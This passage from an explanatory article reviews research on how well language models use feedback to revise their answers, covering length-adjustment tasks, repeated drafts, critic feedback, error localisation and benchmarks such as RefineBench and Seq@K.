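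| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost never failed, so on these tasks the failure occurs mostly in weaker models. But a model's size and age don't reliably predict how well it does. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, matched GLM-5.2 and beat Qwen3.7 Plus. The researchers turned off reasoning modes where possible in the models they ran themselves, so the results may understate what the Qwen3 models can do.

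The study did not test blind resampling, but the exact-length results leave little doubt that the feedback helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine independent drafts, each with an average 5.2% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in at most 38% of cases. With feedback, the model reached 99.6%. Feedback probably helped more here than in the placebo studies of code because it gave the size and direction of the change needed, which a failed test does not.

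GPT-5.6 Sol's repair rate also rose, from 29% in the first round to 75% in the fourth. In other tasks, models tend to fix the easy errors first, and the rate falls. Here, each revision can bring the text closer to its target, so the next round needs a smaller change. But the program doesn't measure quality, so a model could reach the target by adding filler.

### The same draft and the same request

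A model's final answer might be bad because its first draft was bad. To rule this out, the researchers gave pairs of small open models identical drafts for 240 exact-length cases. When both models revised Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. Llama led by 42 to 77 percentage points in all six comparisons, so the difference came from how the models revised.

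The researchers then kept the draft fixed and varied the request, from deleting 50 words to adding 50. They measured the median change in length for each request across ten models, one model at a time. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request tested between deleting 10 words and adding 20. Qwen3 32B could delete too many words and add too few.

Training a model to follow instructions raised the share of edits that changed the length in the right direction from 31% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 39% to 47% for Qwen3 8B. About half of the trained Qwen model's edits left the length unchanged.

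Both trained models seem to have encoded the request. A simple classifier, given their internal activations just before they began to rewrite, correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 88% of the time. This suggests that Qwen had trouble using the information rather than encoding it, although a classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses the same information when it writes.

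The curves are less useful for predicting a whole loop. On separate runs, a model's own curve predicted its changes in length with an average error of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a curve shared by all the models. But for six of the nine models tested, predicting no change was more accurate.

### Returning to earlier drafts

Most failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft (85% for exact length, 79% for word rules and 90% for sentence rules). Between 49% and 71% of failures ended with the same draft three times in a row. Runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the text was from its target. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since a hard case could cause both.

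Extra rounds rarely helped. The researchers continued 144 failed exact-length runs up to round 32, and 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama.

An obvious remedy is to delete the dialogue history, so that the model sees only the task, its current draft and the latest report. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tried this on exact-length runs that had started to repeat. Deletion raised the chance of new text at the next step by 42 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

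On the other rules, deleting the earlier exchange sometimes made repetition more common, but this was partly an artefact. If a model had copied its draft at the first revision, its current draft and report were the same as the first ones, so deletion recreated the prompt that had just produced the copy. The models copied again in 199 of 209 such cases. With those cases excluded, deletion helped Qwen3 14B escape repetition on sentence-length tasks instead of hindering it. Final success still changed by only a few points in nearly every comparison.

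### Critics who know the answer

Excess length is an unusual fault because the model can fix it by removing any 12 words that are not required. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied questions with only one right answer. A critic, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It explained what was wrong with each failed attempt, and a filter masked the final answer if the critic revealed it. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, had up to ten attempts at questions from nine tasks.

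When the feedback included an explanation, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 46.7% when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it reached 96.5% instead of 85.9%. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

The models then levelled off below an estimated ceiling, the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback they received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25% below it on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. For the questions that the two Claude versions never solved, another model, o4-mini, attributed 63 to 100% of the failures, depending on the task, to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The 100% figure is for AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it covers very few failures.

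Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", but the term covers at least two different problems. One is that models repeat wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong, although elimination would eventually have led them to the right one. When the researchers sampled 25 answers per round and discarded those already rejected, accuracy rose but stayed below the ceiling.

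The other problem is that a model may know which line is wrong but lack the skill to calculate the right one. Both Claude versions became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers. In a variant that applied the rules of base-16 arithmetic to the same kind of numbers, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts. The critic also made more mistakes in this variant, which lowered the highest score the models could reach, but they fell short of even that score.

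The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, the length of the reasoning required or how familiar the subject was. Different models also failed on different questions.

### Being told where the error is

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated finding an error from correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first wrong step in each. In one puzzle, the model had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically, and the fourth step of its solution left out "hypochlorite".

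The best model, GPT-4, identified the first wrong step, or correctly said there was none, in 52.9% of solutions. To test correction, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the first error was. The model kept the steps before the error, wrote a different version of the wrong step and continued from there. As a control, they repeated this from a randomly chosen step, which also gives the model another chance but no information about where the error is.

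Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, later repeated the locating test with reasoning models. The table combines results from the two studies, and its last two columns give PaLM 2's repair rates.

| Task | Located by GPT-4 | Located by o3 | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
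| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of the error raised the repair rate by 7 to 24 percentage points over giving it a random location. It also broke fewer right answers on four of the five tasks, between 0 and 11%. Tyen and colleagues conclude that locating errors is the main bottleneck. Their title overstates the result, though, because even with the exact location PaLM 2 failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers on every task.

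Finding the mistake has since become much less of an obstacle on these puzzles. In simulations, Tyen and colleagues found that revision fixed more answers than it broke on most tasks once the supplied location was right about 60 to 70% of the time. Their trained classifier was right 6 to 38% of the time. OpenAI's o3 reaches the 60 to 70% level on all five tasks, although the simulation used PaLM 2 to make the corrections.

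A location helps less when it is only approximate. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model corrected 16.9% of its wrong answers when told only that they were wrong and 19.9% when a detector also marked the suspicious words. A wrong location can make revision less successful. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% when the prompt included the model's own guess at the faulty step. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that models locate errors more reliably when they write their reasoning as separate, complete steps.

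### Whether newer models use feedback better

*RefineBench*, in which models barely improved by criticising themselves, also gives a rough measure of how much it helps to tell a model which requirements its answer failed. In one test, the model received the complete checklist and had to find the failed items itself. In another, called guided refinement, it received only the failed items. The table shows the share of problems on which the fifth answer satisfied the whole checklist.

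| Information given | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Complete checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Failed items only | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Most of the gain came from learning the requirements. Learning which ones the answer had failed added about another 20 points for both models.

With the failed items, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. A checklist item often states what the answer should contain, while the critic's explanation in *Feedback Friction* left the model to derive a masked result, which may explain why scores plateaued there. GPT-5 reached only 79.0%, possibly because Lee and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B reached 30.1% despite doing so well at adjusting the length of a text, so a model's skill at using feedback on one task is a poor predictor of its skill on another.

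Models from 2026 still differ widely. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tasks 16 models could solve within a set number of attempts, with feedback after each failure. On 28 tasks that required specialist reasoning, five independent attempts solved at most about 14%. With a critic's feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 solved many more, but it still failed on half of the tasks after five attempts.

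Feedback can narrow or widen the differences between models. On a test of complex instructions, the gap between the best and worst model was 33 points with five independent attempts and 7 points with feedback. On 40 programming tasks, where the feedback gave details of the failed tests, the gap grew from 11 points to 52. Some models returned the same answer. Other revisions addressed everything in the feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous answer had met.

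Feedback from real users has a similar effect. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in earlier replies without seeing the user's complaint and 89% after seeing it. A small model improved from 26% to 53%, so it failed to fix almost half of the problems even when the user had pointed them out.
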